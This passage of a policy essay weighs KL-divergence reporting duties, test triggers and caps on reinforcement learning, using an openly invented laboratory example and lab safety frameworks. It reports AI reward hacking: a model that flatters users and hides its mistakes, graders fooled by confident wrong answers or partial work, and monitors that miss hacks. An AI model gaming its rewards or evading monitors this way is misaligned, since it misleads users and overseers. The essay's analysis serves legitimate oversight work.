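The laboratory and all figures in this example are invented. The laboratory saves its model after the imitation stage as the original, then trains the model three more times in five months.

| Run | What training rewards | Distance from the previous model | Distance from the original |
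|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (January) | A learned judge, trained on 100,000 comparisons | 3 nats | 3 nats |
| 2 (March) | Unit tests for code | 4 nats | 12 nats |
| 3 (May) | The judge from run 1 again | 2 nats | 18 nats |

Runs 1 and 2 improve the model. Run 3 overoptimizes it, so it flatters users and hides its mistakes, but the judge's scores keep rising and nobody at the laboratory notices.

Under a reporting duty, the laboratory publishes both distances for each run, how it measured them, and what it rewarded. Readers can see that the three runs add up to 9 nats while the final model is 18 nats from the original, and that run 3 reused an old judge, but the laboratory still releases the damaged model. Reporting reduces risk only if the laboratory reports the figures honestly and someone who reads them, such as a regulator, a large customer or a member of the laboratory's own staff, can act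 on them.

Reporting would at least require little compute. If a laboratory measured 10,000 outputs of 10,000 tokens each, 100 times during a run, the measurements would cover 10 billion tokens, or 0.1% of the ten trillion that Redwood Research guessed for one of OpenAI's runs. A duty to report rewards would also make somebody responsible for knowing them. Redwood Research speculates that Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning to reward code because many groups were building training tasks in parallel and nobody had the job of checking all of them.

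Now suppose the rule is a test trigger, set at 10 nats from the last fully tested model. It fires in March, partway through run 2. The model passes, the tested checkpoint becomes the new reference, and training resumes. After run 3 the model is only about 2.5 nats from that checkpoint, so the trigger doesn't fire again and nobody tests for the damage. A trigger like this works if harm builds up over a long distance and the tests can detect it. To catch a case like run 3, the rule would also have to require tests whenever a laboratory starts training on a different reward or returns to an old one.

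How often a trigger fires depends on which version of the model it measures from. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, KL divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps. If a model covers 10 nats in its first 1,000 steps, it will be about 250 nats from its starting point after 5,000. A trigger at every 10 nats from the original would then require 25 rounds of tests, most of them close together near the end. A trigger that measures from the last tested version would require five, evenly spaced, if the model keeps moving in one direction.

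An evidence-based limit might start at 15 nats from the original, given what the laboratory can show about its judge and its unit tests. Runs 1 and 2 fit within that limit, but run 3 has to stop halfway. To use the last 3 nats, the laboratory needs a better judge. If the limit follows the rule from Aouad and colleagues that the budget grows with the logarithm of the amount of preference data, the laboratory needs about 20 times as many comparisons, or 2 million. If the limit follows only the gain that they can guarantee, the laboratory needs about 400 times as many, or 40 million. In either case, most laboratories would look for cheaper evidence, such as expert checks on a sample of the answers the judge rates highest.

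This design depends on comparing the judge with people on answers from the current model, and an auditor would have to confirm that the answers came from that model. A judge can agree with people on the original model's answers and still be wrong about answers from a model 15 nats away.

A fixed legal cap of 10 nats ends run 2 early and prevents run 3. The laboratory avoids the damage but also loses part of the harmless improvement in coding. It can then reset the count to zero by pretraining a new model, partly on text that the capped model wrote. For a cap to reduce risk, harm has to begin only beyond the cap, the same cap has to suit many kinds of reward and training, and the original model has to be safe. The evidence so far makes the first two conditions doubtful, because the point where true reward peaks depends on the judge, the data and the training method.

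### What sets off safety tests today

The closest precedent for a distance trigger is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which the company has since replaced. It required comprehensive testing of a model after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", meaning a performance gain equal to what four times as much pretraining compute would bring, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic measured fine-tuning and similar improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect.

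KL divergence could fill part of that gap by measuring the fine-tuning. But the policy also counted better prompts and better software for running agents, which leave the model unchanged, so an auditor would notice them only by measuring the whole system.

Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six in October 2024 after finding that frequent testing kept its teams from doing more thorough tests and improving their methods. A distance trigger that required testing too often would have the same drawback.

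The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on reports and judgement. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway AI research than any it has analysed publicly.

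OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) mainly uses levels of capability as triggers for safeguards. It concentrates on three areas, including biological and chemical capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and was holding back its largest planned run until it had more evidence of alignment. It took both steps because of an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that a coming model, Astra, might have Critical capability in cyberattacks. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for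 frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese business journalist 卜, describes how OpenAI's guidelines would work. Someone outside the training team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety argument. Each senior leader who reviews the argument can veto the run. If nobody answers a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. A distance trigger could use the same procedures, with the measured distance as one more alert.

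Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is also based on capability levels. Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning evaluations as the core of its risk assessment. In April 2026, it added a new type of level, called a tracked capability level, in some domains.

A voluntary trigger can become a legal requirement. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. A laboratory that tried a distance trigger on its own models would therefore help legislators decide whether to write one into law.

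### Whether a distance trigger would fire sooner

Which trigger fires first depends on the kind of change. Suppose the three invented runs together improve the model as much as doubling its pretraining compute would. Anthropic's 2025 triggers would not have fired by the end of May, because the gain is below fourfold and only five months have passed. The 10-nat trigger would have fired in March. A distance trigger generally fires first when a laboratory does a lot of reinforcement learning in a short time.

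A distance trigger would fire later, or never, for a model trained from scratch, because there is no earlier version to measure from. A laboratory that pretrains a much larger model this way still gets a large jump in capability. Capability tests and compute thresholds cover that case, so a distance rule could not replace them.

A distance trigger would also flag different models than a capability threshold would. A cheap round of fine-tuning can change a model's behavior without changing its test scores, so a distance trigger might flag a small company's chatbot that no capability threshold would cover. Many of these flags would be false alarms, because a change of style can add many nats of distance.

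OpenAI's guidelines are stricter than a distance trigger in that they apply to every frontier run. If the invented laboratory followed them, it would have to make a safety argument before run 3, which the 10-nat trigger missed. A distance trigger could still add a checkpoint in the middle of a long run. On August 7, OpenAI decided that Astra might have Critical cyber capability. Without published distances, outsiders cannot tell whether a 10-nat or a 100-nat trigger would have fired before then.

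### The case for acting during training

A capability test finds an ability once the model has it, and by then the company may already be using the model internally. OpenAI acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. After the Hugging Face incident, it temporarily stopped its research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet.

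Claude Mythos Preview is a more specific example. Quoting the model's system card, Anthropic acknowledges that it was not aware of the level of risk when it first decided to use the model internally. Monitoring during training had shown some loosely similar reward hacking, but staff could not tell how it would carry over to real use.

Measuring distance has an advantage here because nobody has to know in advance which behaviour to look for. It is less clear that the measurement would have helped. Anthropic thinks the behaviour came mainly from accidental misgeneralization, and any long reinforcement learning run moves a model a long way, whether or not something goes wrong. A large distance would have justified more tests before internal use, but the testers still would not have known from it what to test.

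Two papers argue for a limit on theoretical grounds, though neither proposes a law. Aouad and colleagues describe keeping a trained policy within a set divergence budget as a consensus recipe. That fairly describes the theory but not current practice, since several leading training recipes have dropped even the penalty on divergence. Marklund and colleagues hold that if an AI's objective is fixed and scores only outcomes, avoiding catastrophe requires limiting the AI's capabilities.

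### What a cap costs in ability

The strongest objection is that useful abilities may need a lot of movement. The earlier formula for a rare harmful output also gives the movement needed for a single pass-or-fail task, with success in place of harm. The table shows the highest success rate each cap allows, and its last column uses a cap of e¹⁰ on the maximum probability ratio.

| Success before training | 2 nats | 5 nats | 10 nats | Ratio of e¹⁰ |
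|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 58% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 28% | 62% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 18% | 41% | 76% | 2.2% |

A cap of 5 nats therefore does not, in theory, limit performance on tasks that the reference already manages once in a hundred tries, but it greatly limits performance on tasks that the reference almost never manages. These are best cases, because real training also uses some of the allowed distance on changes of style.

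The ratio limit caps both a one-in-a-million skill and a one-in-a-million danger at 2.2%. The limit with the best safety guarantee therefore also does the most to prevent new abilities. Marklund and colleagues recognise this tension. They think the promise of very capable AI lies in doing things that people don't know how to do, and that such things are rare or absent in any model that imitates people.

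Experiments from 2025 and 2026 fit this pattern, though most tested penalties, not caps. Kaczér and colleagues found that a KL penalty only slightly reduced performance on school mathematics, which the model could already do fairly well, but blocked nearly all learning of arithmetic with swapped operators, which was new to it. Ivison and colleagues' command-line agents also received less reward with a penalty, and Nvidia's long run recovered its coding scores only after a reset.

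Shenfeld and colleagues' results are more favourable to a cap, since reinforcement learning taught their models new tasks with less movement than imitation did. But the models were small and the tasks fairly short. Neither their work nor the penalty experiments show how much a 10-nat cap would limit a frontier agent that works for days, so a legislator who set one now would be guessing.

The limit would be less of a burden if it varied by subject. A regulator could allow a large distance on mathematics and a small one on, say, conversations with distressed users. This helps only if training on one subject doesn't change the model's behavior on others. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes bad behavior on unrelated subjects, is a reason to keep measuring the distance on every subject.

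### Targets and competitors

Any legal limit gives developers a reason to shift effort to whatever it does not count. A developer with few nats left in its budget could put more artificial examples into pretraining, wrap the model in better software, or pick the best of many answers after release. Some of this would be harmless, but some would apply the same optimization pressure where nobody measures it.

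Numerical limits written into law are also hard to update, which is a problem in a field where the right numbers keep changing. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and says the threshold has been hard to put into practice. It has also stopped listing the exact controls that future models will need, because it found such lists too rigid. If a company struggles to keep its own definitions stable for six months, a distance limit written into a statute would probably become outdated. A statute could instead require measurement of the distance and let an agency set the limit.

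Competition is the objection that has most influenced company policy. According to GovAI, Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research.

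In his personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people. He pointed out that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

The commitments that remain depend on what others do. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their level of risk reduction. A distance limit could be conditional in the same way, but each laboratory would then need to know its rivals' distances. A reporting duty could also supply that information.

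OpenAI now makes a similar argument for common rules. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes a proposal for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as confidence in safety grows, and developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards are adequate. This resembles an evidence-based limit, but it restricts what a model can do rather than how far training has moved it. OpenAI suggests judging when a model reaches a threshold by combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with other tests. The proposal does not specify the thresholds.

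Perplexity tracks progress in pretraining, where a model's distance from an earlier version means little. It is a poor guide to reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable, or much worse behaved, without making it better at predicting text. A rule could therefore use both measures, perplexity for pretraining and distance for reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's pause is mixed evidence on whether developers will hold back without a law. No law required the pause, and OpenAI says that pausing greatly set back its research. But the pause was short, and KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI has since resumed reinforcement learning on its most advanced systems. A law would bind every developer in its market, but not a laboratory abroad that doesn't sell there. Reporting duties and test triggers would put developers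 under the law at the smallest disadvantage, because they would delay work by days without making models less capable.

### Improving the reward instead

A laboratory could also improve its rewards instead of capping distance. The earlier model gives a right answer 30% of the time and, 10% of the time, a wrong answer that the checker accepts. In theory, full training leaves the model right 75% of the time and wrong 25%. A cap at half that distance, 0.46 nats, leaves it right 65% of the time and wrong but accepted 22%, with the checker rejecting the rest. If the developers instead repair the checker so that it catches half of the wrong answers it used to accept, full training leaves the model right 86% of the time and wrong 14%. That is more right answers and fewer accepted wrong answers than under the cap.

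Labs prefer this route. OpenAI lists better reward models among the changes it made for its most capable models, and 卜 reports that its guidelines call for AI agents to find and repair faulty training tasks. Anthropic checks its training tasks for exploitable rewards before a run. If it finds a hack during the run, it tries to correct the reward or the task that allowed it.

Developers can repair a flaw only after they find it. Anthropic's checks before training found many faulty tasks but missed others, which it then trained on. When Anthropic tested its training monitor on known hacks, the monitor missed some, including one in which a model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it, and others in which the model completed only the part of a task that the grader would check. Redwood Research adds that selecting against the hacks developers can see may merely push a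 model towards hacks that are harder to see.

A limit on distance is most useful against the flaws that remain after all this, because it works even if nobody has found them. But it holds back right answers along with wrong ones. An evidence-based limit at least encourages laboratories to repair the judge, which is the better remedy, by letting them train further if they prove they have done so. That is difficult to prove, because a laboratory can count its comparisons and the bugs it has fixed, but the evidence that matters is how often the reward is wrong on outputs the model has not yet learned to produce.
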